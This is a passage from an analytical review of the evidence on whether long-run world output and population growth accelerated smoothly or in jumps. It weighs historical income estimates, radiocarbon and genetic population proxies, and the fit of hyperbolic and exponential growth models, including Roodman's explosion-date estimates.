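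For Italy, Spain and most other countries, historians use an indirect method that needs less data. They use wages and prices to estimate how much food people bought, and assume that farms produced that amount. They then use the share of people living in towns to estimate the share of output that came from outside farming. If farm output is 80 and the estimated non-farm share is 20%, total output is 80/(1 − 0.2) = 100.

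The trends below are annual growth rates of income per person from van Zanden and Bolt's *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*.

| England (Britain from 1708) | Growth | Holland | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270–1348 | 0.11% | 1353–1572 | 0.23% |
| 1353–1663 | 0.02% | 1573–1648 | 0.21% |
| 1664–1707 | 0.79% | 1649–1807 | 0.17% |
| 1708–1822 | 0.32% | | |

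Over the whole period, income per person grew at a trend rate of about 0.17% a year in England and 0.20% in Holland, so it took roughly 400 and 350 years to double. Van Zanden and Bolt conclude that growth was slow but persistent. English income hardly grew for three centuries and then rose fastest in the decades before 1707, while growth in Holland slowed slightly, so growth did not accelerate smoothly in either country. But income in two small countries is not a strong test of a theory that growth accelerates with scale, because such a theory concerns total output in a connected world.

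Broadberry (2020) reports in *Dating the Great Divergence* that incomes in Italy and Spain rose and fell between 1300 and 1800 without lasting gain. Incomes rose in both Italy and Britain after the Black Death, but only Britain kept its gains as population recovered. Broadberry thinks the important change was that British income stopped falling back, not that it rose faster in good periods. In the eighteenth century, British income per person and population finally grew together. Annual growth in income per person rose from 0.19% between 1700 and the 1750s to 0.44% between the 1750s and the 1800s, while population growth rose from 0.30% to 0.77%. Total output growth thus rose from about 0.5% to 1.2% a year.

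Clark disputes even the English growth, since a day's wages bought no more in 1800 than in 1550. Broadberry replies that people worked more days per year, so their annual income could rise even though their daily wage did not. Clark saw little direct evidence of longer working years when he reviewed Maddison's book, but later research comparing daily wages with annual contracts supports Broadberry.

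Clark's criticism of the indirect method is harder to answer. Only 3.5% of English people lived in towns in the mid-sixteenth century, which would suggest that 70–80% of workers were in farming and similar occupations. But the share in men's wills from around 1570 is 60%, because many craftsmen and traders lived in the countryside. Van Zanden and Bolt show that estimated English income per person rises by 150% between 1250 and 1820 when historians add up output, but by only 50% when they use the indirect method. Some of Italy's apparent stagnation may therefore come from the method.

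### The dispute over China

Broadberry and two colleagues estimated Chinese output from 980 to 1850, and estimated that income per person fell by 40% between 1020 and 1850. The economist Peter Solar pointed out that grain output determines almost 75% of estimated GDP in 1840, the base year. Silk, tea, printing and shipping do not appear separately, and the sectors keep the same weights for nearly nine centuries. An estimate built this way would miss much of the growth in new industries.

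Broadberry gives the figures for 1690–1840 his highest reliability grade, which implies an error of less than 5%. Van Zanden and Bolt consider such margins misleading because they reflect only how accurately grain is measured, not how well it represents the rest of the economy. They think the Chinese decline is probably overstated. However, another team used more varied data for 1738 to 1850 and found that output-based estimates agreed fairly closely with estimates based on Beijing wages.

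The dispute also affects the comparison with Europe. Historians start from relative incomes in the nineteenth century and work backwards, so if they underestimate Chinese growth, they overestimate how rich China was earlier. Broadberry dates Europe's lead over China's richest region to the early eighteenth century. The historian Jack Goldstone places it after 1800.

The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has incorporated many of the new national estimates. Its latest release, described in Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024), has close to 2,800 data points before 1820, compared with Maddison's 158. The documentation in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains that many of the new release's points come from the indirect method. Regional averages start only in 1820, so better national data have not yet produced a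 better world average for earlier dates. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that there were pockets of growth before 1820 but that the world economy accelerated only afterwards, though its new early evidence covers just 13 countries.

### How far income errors matter

The next table divides growth in Roodman's GWP series into doublings of population and doublings of income per person.

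| Period | Doublings of population | Doublings of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 CE to 1500 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 1820 to 2019 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Over such long spans, errors in income matter much less than errors in population. If Clark is right and income was about $700 throughout the period before 1820, GWP doubled every 1,855 years before 1 CE and every 690 years between 1 CE and 1820, compared with 1,780 and 560 years in Roodman's series. Growth still speeds up about 2.7-fold between the two periods, compared with 3.2-fold in Roodman's series. Using Biraben's population estimate for 1 CE, however, makes growth from 1 CE to 1500 slower than growth before 1 CE.

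Income estimates matter more over a few centuries, when population may not even double. Between 1000 and 1500, the choice between DeLong's and Maddison's incomes changes the doubling time of GWP by more than a third. Forecasters therefore need good estimates of both income and population to tell whether growth was already accelerating in the late Middle Ages, and for most of the world neither exists. After 1820, income accounts for more than half of the doublings, but historians have much better data for that period.

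## What archaeology and genetics add

Archaeologists and geneticists can study past population growth without using the guessed totals. Measurements of the growth rate at different times before 1500 would be the most useful evidence.

### How radiocarbon dates become a population estimate

Plants and animals take in a radioactive form of carbon while they are alive, and it decays at a steady rate after they die, so laboratories can date charcoal, seeds and bones. In 1987 the archaeologist John Rick proposed using the number of dates from each period as a sign of how many people were alive, a method known here as the radiocarbon population proxy. More people light more fires and eat more meals, so they leave more remains for archaeologists to find and date.

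Contreras and Codding, in *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction*, describe how researchers turn dates into a population curve. The main steps are:

- **Collecting.** Researchers gather the dates from a region and drop those with large measurement errors. Many also group dates of similar age from the same site, so that one thoroughly studied site does not look like a crowd.
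- **Summing.** Each date is really a range of possible years. If a nutshell is equally likely to come from any year between 6,000 and 5,900 years ago, it adds one hundredth to each of those years. The total for all finds is called a summed probability distribution.
- **Correcting for loss.** Older remains have had more time to rot or wash away. The usual correction compares the volcanic deposits that survive on land with the record of eruptions in ice cores, which erosion on land does not affect. By this formula, remains from 13,000 years ago are only about 42% as likely to survive as remains from 6,000 years ago.

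The resulting curve tracks relative population size, so it can show that a population doubled but not whether it grew from one million to two million or from five million to ten million.

### When the method can fail

Contreras and Codding list three assumptions behind the method. The amount of datable material people left must be proportional to their number, the amount that survives must be proportional to what they left, and archaeologists must date a representative sample of it.

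The first assumption is the most troublesome for the growth debate. *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates* describes waste as rising less than proportionally with population. If this relationship never changed, it would lower every measured growth rate by the same proportion and not hide an acceleration. But it may change when people live differently. Suppose farmers leave twice as much datable material per person as hunter-gatherers because they stay in one place and store grain. The curve would then double when a region took up farming, even if its population stayed the same. At typical prehistoric growth rates, a real doubling of the population took well over a thousand years. Rick warned from the beginning that researchers should compare only populations with similar technology and environments, which rules out the comparison that matters most here,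 between hunter-gatherers and farmers.

Settlement patterns can mislead in a similar way. Bevan and Crema (2020), in *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity*, warn of distortions when people gather into a few large settlements or spread out into many small ones. Some archaeologists therefore draw more limited conclusions from the method. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) treats its 2,083 dates from Colombia as a measure of human activity rather than population size, since more dates could also mean more intensive work or more frequent use of the same sites.

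The standard correction for loss lowers the estimated growth rate by about 0.009 percentage points a year at 13,000 years ago, 0.017 points at 6,000 years ago and 0.033 points at 2,000 years ago. Prehistoric growth was only a few hundredths of a per cent a year, so an error in the correction could hide a real acceleration or create a false one. Contreras and Codding use simulated data to show that a single global formula can be badly wrong for a particular landscape, and that corrections based on the ages of local landforms work better.

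Archaeologists also use radiocarbon less for the last thousand years, because they have other ways to date recent sites. The method is therefore weakest for the centuries just before 1500.

Recent work has improved the statistical analysis of radiocarbon samples. *Analysis of the abundance of radiocarbon samples as count data* (de Navascués, Burgarella and Jakobsson, 2025) analyses the number of samples directly instead of summing probabilities. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) estimates when samples became more or less frequent. Neither method can show whether a change in the number of samples reflects a change in the number of people.

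Over shorter periods, radiocarbon dates broadly agree with other evidence of population change. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* reports that the numbers of tree-ring and radiocarbon dates from the region both rise until the late thirteenth century and then fall quickly. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds that radiocarbon dates broadly agree with the share of young people in cemeteries, which indicates birth rates. The European comparison spans the change from foraging to farming, but the cemetery data have wide margins of error and do not measure death rates, so they cannot confirm how fast population grew.

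### What each view predicts

The views imply different population curves for the period between the end of the last ice age and 1500.

| View | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Continuous acceleration | The growth rate rises over the millennia as population grows, with random ups and downs. Among regions cut off from one another, larger populations grow faster. |
| Growth modes | Growth is very slow among foragers, then much faster but steady once farming dominates. |
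| One-off transition around the industrial revolution | The growth rate shows no lasting rise until the last few centuries. Bursts, plateaus and declines are all possible before then. |

If the early record is too poor to tell, the curves may be too noisy or too dependent on corrections to match any of these patterns reliably.

### Similar growth among foragers and farmers

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) reports the result that fits these predictions least well. It uses 7,900 summed radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year (±0.003 percentage points), doubling about every 1,700 years. Without the correction for the loss of older material, the estimate is 0.053%.

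Zahid and colleagues then compared this with published growth rates based on radiocarbon dates from Australia, Europe and North America as a whole. The rates were all similar, although the Europeans were farmers or taking up farming. The team concluded that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate, and that populations everywhere grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years.

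They argue that such slow growth needs an explanation. On their assumptions about survival, it implies that women bore an average of 4.11 children, and an average of 4.15 would have doubled the growth rate. Something must therefore have kept births and deaths very nearly equal for thousands of years. Because the growth rate was similar in very different environments, they suggest that the cause was the global climate, human biology or both. A Malthusian economy would also keep births and deaths nearly equal, but it would produce the same growth rate everywhere only if technology improved equally fast everywhere.

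This fits poorly with Hanson's growth modes. He estimates that the hunter population doubled every 224,000 years until farming took over, but the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado doubled over 100 times as fast. Growth may still have jumped around the end of the ice age, but if so, a warmer and steadier climate would be a more likely cause than farming.

Steady population growth of 0.041% a year for 7,000 years also fits poorly with Kremer's theory that larger populations grow faster. At that rate, a population grows about 18-fold. Under the theory, the growth rate should also have risen 18-fold if the scale exponent (B) is 1, or almost fivefold if it is Roodman's 0.55.

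However, a rise of that size is hard to see in the data. A curve with B = 0.55 that starts and ends at the same populations as the exponential curve falls below it by a factor of at most 1.7 in between. With B = 1, the largest gap is a factor of about 2.5. The data stay within a factor of 1.5 of the fitted exponential curve about 90% of the time, and fitting the curve would shrink any gap. The data are therefore stronger evidence against B = 1 than against B = 0.55. Zahid and colleagues did not fit a hyperbolic curve for comparison. They also measured growth only over the period when it was clearly exponential. This excludes the years from 6,000 to 3,000 years ago, when the number of dates in Wyoming and Colorado levelled off and then fell. Dates from North America as a whole show no such decline, so slower growth or emigration in that region may explain it.

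Similar growth on different continents also doesn't rule out important differences. North America's overall growth rate is 0.05% a year, with a margin of 0.03 percentage points. By Kremer's figures, the Old World had about 29 times as many people as the Americas in 1500, on little more than twice the land. If both began with the same population density in 10,000 BCE, the Old World needed to grow only about 0.02 points a year faster to gain that lead, which is within the margin.

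Zahid and colleagues also cite a growth rate of 0.043% a year for the whole world, which they call a completely independent cross-check. The figure comes from an earlier version of HYDE, which compiles older estimates, so its agreement with their result adds little support.

### Bursts and plateaus

Growth varied widely over shorter periods. Even in Wyoming and Colorado, population in some centuries rose or fell more than ten times as fast as the long-run average. Some of the sharpest spikes probably come from converting radiocarbon dates to calendar years, but simulations by Zahid and colleagues indicate that many of the swings are real features of the dates.

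Ben Garfinkel reviewed a set of regional curves for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Most show a large burst of growth within a fairly short period, often followed by a long plateau or a decline. The archaeologists who produced them typically link the burst to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel thought this evidence was better grounded than the guessed world totals and at least weakly at odds with growth in proportion to size. He worked from published graphs and ran no statistical tests of his own.

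Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel, tested Kremer's relation on radiocarbon data in a master's thesis. Lintz found no consistent tendency for growth to be faster when population was larger. Populations jumped a few times and otherwise mostly stagnated. China's seems to have stayed about level for thousands of years after farming began there, and no clear long-run pattern appeared until the last few hundred years. Lintz cautioned that much of the work was rushed because of illness and a part-time job, but believed that the main results would hold after corrections.

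Other regions show similar irregularity, with different timing:

- In South America, according to Stanford News' *Populations of early human settlers grew like an 'invasive species'*, people spread quickly after arriving, declined as they overused their resources, and then stayed at a constant number for a long time. Exponential growth began only about 5,500 years ago.
- In eastern North America, *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* identifies long periods of little change, four of significant growth and two of significant decline. Population roughly doubled between 6,900 and 5,200 years ago, and much of this growth came before people there domesticated plants. Farming cannot have caused growth that preceded it.

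In *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*, Wirtz, Antunes and colleagues (2024) used 178,833 dates from between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. They found cycles of population boom and bust on all six inhabited continents, each lasting about four to eight centuries. In Europe, the cycles closely matched those in 20 largely independent reconstructions of settlement, with peaks less than 75 years apart.

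Wirtz and colleagues suggest that variations in the sun's output affected how stable the climate was, and that a stable climate made it easier for people to feed themselves. The phases of growth on each continent matched those of solar activity about 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for unrelated series. Solar activity also affects how much radioactive carbon the atmosphere contains, and therefore the dating, but the researchers ruled this out as the cause of the match. If they are right, an outside influence drove many of the bursts, so the bursts need not reflect population size or farming. The study cannot show whether growth accelerated in the long run, because the researchers removed the long-run trend from each series before comparing them.

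*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) offers more support for a feedback between people and ideas. Lima and colleagues found waves of population growth in eight regions, lasting 365 years on average. Within almost every wave, the growth rate first rose with population, then fell. This pattern, which they liken to the industrial revolution, occurred among both foragers and farmers. They propose that new techniques supported more people, who developed better techniques, until competition for resources slowed growth.

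This evidence is weaker than it looks. Lima and colleagues smoothed each series with a 200-year average and picked out the stretches of uninterrupted growth. Any smooth rise from a low point to a high point starts and ends with growth near zero and is fastest in between, whatever caused it. Even if the feedback was real, a wave that ends after four centuries contributes to acceleration over ten thousand years only if later waves are faster or longer.

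Archaeologists have not settled whether farming was a unique turning point. *A model of long-term population growth* leaves open whether the spread of farming was a revolution or one example of a more general process, in which new ways to produce food sometimes started a wave of growth.

### Whether bursts count against continuous acceleration

Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's review, argued that the regional curves do not favour distinct jumps over continuous acceleration. When he simulated growth that accelerates continuously but with random shocks, individual histories looked much like the archaeological ones. Two exponential curves joined at a well-chosen date can fit such a history well even though the underlying growth process did not change at that date. He also noticed that researchers linked the bursts to different events in different regions, and that many regions had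 farming long before the supposed turning point. Garfinkel did not know whether archaeologists identify intensive farming independently of the bursts or apply the term to whatever farming came before one. If they define it by the bursts, the link between intensive farming and bursts is circular.

Adding regions together also hides the jumps. Lima and colleagues estimate that the main shift came about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia and 2,300 in Australia. These dates are rough because the method assumes exactly one break and would find one even in steady exponential growth. But if regions did surge thousands of years apart, world population could have accelerated fairly smoothly even though each region grew in bursts.

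Christiano's deeper objection is to the proxy itself. He expected that if he looked closely, he would not trust it at all to track changes in growth while people were changing how they lived and what they made. He had not studied the method in detail and said he would welcome the opinion of someone who had. He made a partial exception for the Chinese series, the only one he thought might count as evidence on its own, but he expected Roodman's model to fit even that data better than a sequence of exponential curves would.

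Garfinkel thought there was about a one-third chance that the radiocarbon data are almost completely uninformative about which view is right. He also accepted Roodman's criticism that evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against every B above 0. He had concentrated on B = 1 because the radiocarbon graphs could at least tentatively distinguish it from exponential growth, while values in between were harder to tell apart. Roodman called the radiocarbon research his favourite part of the review and found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

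The radiocarbon evidence makes a close link between population and growth less likely, especially in the strict form Kremer proposed, but a weaker link with large random shocks remains possible. The evidence also gives little support to the idea that farming caused a single worldwide jump.

### Why effective population size is not a head count

Geneticists can estimate past population sizes from the DNA of living people. More mutations arise in larger populations, so greater genetic diversity suggests more ancestors. But geneticists estimate the effective population size, which *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* describes as a theoretical construct that links a real population to a simpler, idealised one. It is roughly how many people an idealised population, with random mating and a constant size, would need to have the same genetic diversity as the real one. Estimates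 for humans are often around 10,000, far below the number of people alive at almost any time in the last hundred thousand years.

One reason for the gap is that small generations affect effective population size far more than large ones do. If a population numbers 100,000 for nine generations and 1,000 for one, its average size is about 90,000, but its effective size is about 9,200.

The two numbers can move in opposite directions. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people live in neighbouring valleys, and one develops better farming, wipes out the other and grows to 40,000. The total population has doubled, but genetic diversity has fallen because the other group's lineages have disappeared, so a geneticist might infer that the population shrank. A commenter on Garfinkel's review raised this problem and noted that ancient DNA reveals many such replacements. Garfinkel agreed that the genetic datasets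 he had used probably could not show how total population changed. The same problem affects Hanson's estimate of growth in the hunting era, which relies partly on genetic evidence.

Under favourable conditions, geneticists can convert effective population size into a head count. *Differences in local population history at the finest level* does this for Estonia, and the result closely matches historical estimates except in the last three generations. The method only roughly reproduces the sharp swings that historians report between 1500 and 1700, though. It works for a well-studied population over recent centuries, but testing the growth theories would require similar accuracy for much of the world over ten thousand years.

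In *Population and Technology*, a preliminary draft, Birchenall (2007) used genetic diversity to test Kremer's theory across regions. Africans are the most genetically diverse, so Birchenall inferred that sub-Saharan Africa had the largest population before farming. Yet farming began later there than elsewhere, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But a population can also be diverse because it is old, and humans have lived in Africa longest. Birchenall acknowledged that existing methods could not separate the effects of age and size, so the test does not establish that the region with the most people took up farming late.

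## Which curve fits the record better

Regional archaeological evidence is too irregular to show how growth changed during the farming era, so both sides also argue over which curve best fits the world totals. Several very different curves fit well. Statistical tests rule out a single constant growth rate for all of history, which nobody defends, but they have not shown whether growth accelerated continuously or in distinct jumps.

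### Why a straight line proves little

Roodman plots gross world product since 10,000 BCE on a graph with two logarithmic scales, one for output and one for the number of years left until 2050. On these scales, hyperbolic growth with an explosion date of 2050 appears as a straight line. The points lie near such a line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle waves around it.

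Much of this neatness comes from the scales. The two centuries from 1820 to 2019 take up about a third of the graph's width, slightly more than the ten thousand years before 1 CE. If the scale measured years until 2100 instead, those two centuries would take up about a quarter. Output rises about 46,000-fold from the bottom of the graph to the top, so large errors look small. Replacing the atlas's population for 1 CE with Biraben's would turn an acceleration into a slowdown, but it would move the point for 1 CE by less than 4% of the graph's height.

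A history with one abrupt jump in the growth rate can look similar. Suppose an economy grew by 0.05% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and by 2% a year afterwards. On Roodman's scales, this invented history deviates from a straight line between its end points by at most about 15% of the graph's height. The real series deviates by up to about 9%, so it is only a little straighter.

The invented economy also appears to have a positive scale exponent (B), even though its size has no effect on its growth. Between the middle of its slow era and the middle of its fast one, output rises about 440-fold and the growth rate 40-fold, which corresponds to a B of about 0.6, close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

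Hanson suggests plotting the growth rate against the size of the economy, which avoids choosing a date such as 2050. The plot looks messier because growth rates are noisier than totals. He saw a rough staircase in it, which is the shape growth modes would produce.

### Why a model must specify its errors

Any curve fits the data if its supporters can dismiss every gap as error. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman gives the example of a theory that population follows the Manhattan skyline. To be testable, a model must also state what its errors should look like, usually that they average zero and do not depend on the date or on one another. A wrong curve tends to violate these assumptions. For example, if the curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps growing, all the later errors have the same sign.

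Hanson fitted his curves to 54 output estimates by minimising the squared errors in the logarithm of output. The sum of four exponentials fitted better, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. However, the exponentials' errors form waves that last roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring errors are therefore correlated, so the better fit is weaker evidence for the exponentials than it would be if the 54 points were independent measurements.

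The comparison also treats the hyperbola as a fixed path through time, although shocks would keep pushing real history away from that path. Hanson's result is evidence against hyperbolic growth without shocks, which neither Roodman nor Christiano defends.

### Paying for extra parameters

A parameter is a number the researcher adjusts to fit the data. A hyperbola has three parameters, which are s, B and the explosion date. Hanson's four exponentials have eight, a starting size and a growth rate for each. Extra parameters improve the fit even when the simpler model is true, so a fair comparison must penalise them.

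The Bayesian information criterion, a common score for which lower is better, adds a penalty for each parameter equal to the natural logarithm of the number of data points. With 54 points, the five extra parameters add about 20 to the score, while cutting the typical error from 10% to 1.8% lowers it by about 185. The exponentials therefore score much better than a smooth hyperbola despite their extra parameters, although the gain would be smaller after allowing for correlation between the errors. The result could be different against a hyperbola with random shocks.

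Christiano makes a similar point in terms of probability. A theory with more parameters spreads its initial probability over more possible histories. Suppose a theory allows growth to have jumped in any two of 20 periods. There are 190 possible pairs of periods, so each pair starts with about 1/190 of the theory's probability. The best pair has to fit the record well enough to make up for that low starting probability.

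This is also his objection to joined exponentials, whose extra parameters let them fit even the continuous, noisy histories he simulated. He thinks people consider three exponentials only because of a popular impression that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were distinct events. In his view, Garfinkel cannot rely on that impression while dismissing the early population figures as guesswork. Christiano adds that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly.

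Garfinkel replied that a transition need not look like two exponentials added together, since new techniques spread unevenly across the world. He also doesn't think a single curve is more plausible because it is simpler. He would be surprised if one equation with a few fixed parameters described economies as different as those of foragers, farmers and factory workers.

He also distrusts the method more generally. When something's growth rate has recently risen a lot, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits acceptably, but he suspects that a one-off change is more often the cause. This is a hunch, and he gives no count of past cases. Still, penalties for extra parameters cannot settle this part of the dispute, because the answer depends on how much early and modern economies have in common.

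### Fitting only the years before 1700

All sides agree that growth rose around the industrial revolution, so Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population figures that stop in 1700. He reports in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of 1.

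The interval is wide. World population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. With a B of 0.5, the growth rate would have risen 12-fold, while with a B of −0.2 it would have fallen by almost two thirds. The regression therefore shows neither that growth accelerated before 1700 nor that it was steady.

A simple calculation helps explain the low estimates. In Kremer's figures, population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500. Each value of B gives a different smooth curve between those points, and so a different population in 1 CE.

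| B | Implied population in 1 CE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 231 million |
| 0.2 | 170 million |
| 0.55 | 77 million |
| 1 | 29 million |

The atlas's low figure of 170 million people in 1 CE corresponds to a B of about 0.2, and Biraben's 255 million implies a B slightly below 0. A smooth curve with Roodman's B of 0.55 requires a population less than half the atlas's figure. Starting the curve from 8 million people instead of 4 million raises the required population to about 118 million, which is still below the atlas's figure. Supporters of a B near 0.55 must therefore assume either that the population in 1 CE was much smaller than historians think or that large shocks held back growth in the following centuries.

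The regression result also depends on how the data are weighted. In Kremer's figures, most of the acceleration before 1700 happens around 5000 BCE. Weighting intervals by length, as he prefers, would give the interval before that date over 40% of the total weight, much more than it would get if all intervals counted equally.

Christiano prefers comparing average growth over long periods to running a regression on growth rates. If the economy grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have produced 13,000-fold growth. In Roodman's gross world product series, the increase over those ten thousand years was about 49-fold. Garfinkel answered that a higher average in one period could still be chance, and that a regression is the way to check. Christiano's comparison also depends on its end date, because trade and American crops were already raising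 growth between 1500 and 1700.

Garfinkel gave his own result little weight. He used ordinary random errors instead of Roodman's method, and he thought the data were too poor to support any result that depends on such choices. If he had accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700, he would count the record as consistent with hyperbolic growth only if the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5.

### Separate curves for separate periods

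Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits world population with one curve before about 1700 and another afterwards. Both follow the same rule:

growth rate = (1/T)·(1 + N/N₀)

N is population, T is a time constant in years, and N₀ is a fixed population size. When N is far below N₀, the growth rate is nearly constant, so growth is close to exponential. When N is far above N₀, the growth rate is nearly proportional to population, as it is when B is 1.

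| | Before about 1700 | From about 1700 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2,800 years | 593 years |
| N₀ | 390 million | 443 million |
| Explosion date | 3130 | 2030 |

From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, the fitted growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,940 years. The growth rate then rises slowly, to about 0.09% a year by the late seventeenth century. In 1693, where the two curves cross, it jumps to about 0.39%. Over the whole period before the jump, its rise corresponds to an average B of about 0.2, which is inside Garfinkel's interval. On this account, growth depended weakly on scale for most of history and then changed abruptly.

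Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, but coal made little difference to world growth before the nineteenth century. Yakovenko's fits have no standard errors or model of random shocks, and they use HYDE for the years before 1800. Roodman avoids HYDE because its compilers interpolated between older estimates, which makes the data look more informative than they are. The smooth exponential growth before 3000 BCE may partly reflect that interpolation.

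The explosion date of 2030 is uncertain too. Yakovenko cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000. Each date gave a decent fit with a slightly different exponent. Yakovenko chose 2030 because it was the only date that gave a good fit to the slower growth since 2000 with a formula in which population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of exploding.

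Ron Nielsen argues that growth was hyperbolic throughout. But *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) fits three separate hyperbolas to the population record, from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE and from 1400 to 1950, with transitions between them, one of which lasts a thousand years. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) extends the analysis back two million years. Its latest hyperbola goes to infinity in 2037, but population left that curve around 1950.

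Christiano's objection to joined exponentials applies equally to joined hyperbolas. Each piece needs its own parameters, and the researcher chooses where it starts and ends. The same population would also grow more slowly on the hyperbola after 500 CE than on the one before 500 BCE, which a single unchanging feedback loop between people and ideas does not predict.

*Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained* (Nielsen 2016) fits hyperbolas with a B of 1 to Maddison's figures and concludes that the industrial revolution did not change the path of growth. The population curve gives only about 115 million people in 1 CE, where Nielsen acknowledges a large discrepancy. The GDP curve implies infinite output in 1979, when GWP was about $20 trillion.

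Yakovenko and Nielsen both favour graphs of 1 divided by the quantity, on which a hyperbola with a B of 1 becomes a straight line. These graphs compress the recent past. On a graph of 1 divided by GWP that starts in the year 1000, everything since 1820 falls in the bottom sixth, so a change of path in the industrial era is hard to see.

### What Roodman's test rejects

Roodman tested the full record with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under a general model and under a restricted version of it. The general model was his hyperbolic model with random shocks. The restricted version also had shocks, but its underlying growth rate stayed constant from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A test statistic above about 3.8 rejects constant underlying growth at the usual 5% level. Roodman's statistic was 61.7, and for world population it was 41.6.

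This is strong evidence that growth did not stay constant, but it does not show whether growth rose gradually or in jumps. The invented economy with one jump in 1700 would almost certainly fail the same test. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel notes that Roodman mostly compares hyperbolic growth with a constant rate, whereas Garfinkel compares it with a step change around the industrial revolution.

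### Why rejecting B = 1 does not reject acceleration

Garfinkel accepted that evidence against Kremer's B of 1 is not evidence against acceleration in general, because growth speeds up with size whenever B is above 0. But the size of B matters a great deal to a forecaster. The next table starts with an economy growing at 3% a year and assumes it follows the growth equation exactly from then on.

| B | Growth in output before the growth rate reaches 30% | Years until 30% growth | Years until the explosion date |
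|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 30 | 33 |
| 0.55 | 66-fold | 55 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 100,000-fold | 150 | 167 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion-fold | 300 | 333 |

On this basis, B would have to be at least about 0.4 for growth to reach 30% by 2100. Garfinkel's interval includes such values, but it also includes many smaller positive values that would put explosive growth well beyond this century. Evidence that B is above 0 would therefore show that growth accelerates with scale, but not that the historical trend leads to explosive growth soon.

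### How far the explosion date moves

Roodman fitted his model to several versions of the record. The dates below are medians, calculated from the last value in each series.

| Data | B | Explosion date | Standard error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
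| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| Preferred data with early GWP reduced | 0.49 | 2050 | |
| Preferred data with early GWP increased | 0.62 | 2043 | |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | |
| DeLong's GWP series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 | |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |
| World income per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 |
| French income per person | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 |

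Across the four main GWP samples, the predicted date of the explosion ranges from 2041 to 2073. Roodman prefers one figure per decade after 1950 because annual data may contain short-term swings around a trend, which would lower the estimate of B. This choice alone moves the date by about 20 years. New data also move the date. Adding the years 2000 to 2019 to the preferred series postpones the explosion from 2031 to 2047, a delay of 16 years for 19 more years of data. The date in the DeLong estimate has already passed.

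Changing the early figures seems to matter less, but Roodman's check is mild. He multiplied or divided GWP by about 2.7 in 10,000 BCE and by about 2.1 in 1 CE, with smaller changes at later dates. All the early figures move in the same direction, so growth between them changes little. The check does not cover an error at a single date, such as a population figure for 1 CE that is half the true value when the figures for nearby dates are right.

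The model gives absurd results for income per person when it starts from the beginning of the record. In the median simulation, world income explodes in 6822 BCE and French income, which Roodman uses as a proxy for the most advanced economies, in 6674 BCE. Actual income barely changed for thousands of years and then rose very quickly. The model needs a large B to match the rise, but with a large B it cannot reproduce the long flat stretch. Roodman had warned that the equation suits income per person less well than total output, because people reinvest total output.

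### Where the model fails

Roodman also checked whether the errors follow the pattern his model requires. Given one GWP figure, the model predicts a range of possibilities for the next, and the actual figure falls at some percentile of that range. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one percentile should not help predict the next.

The samples with annual data fail both requirements. The preferred sample passes the test for even spread, but Roodman notes that this may only be because it has 35 observations instead of 97. It fails the test for independence. The percentiles for 1820, 1870 and 1913 climb steadily, so growth in the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted. They fall at every step from 1960 onwards, because growth has not accelerated as predicted.

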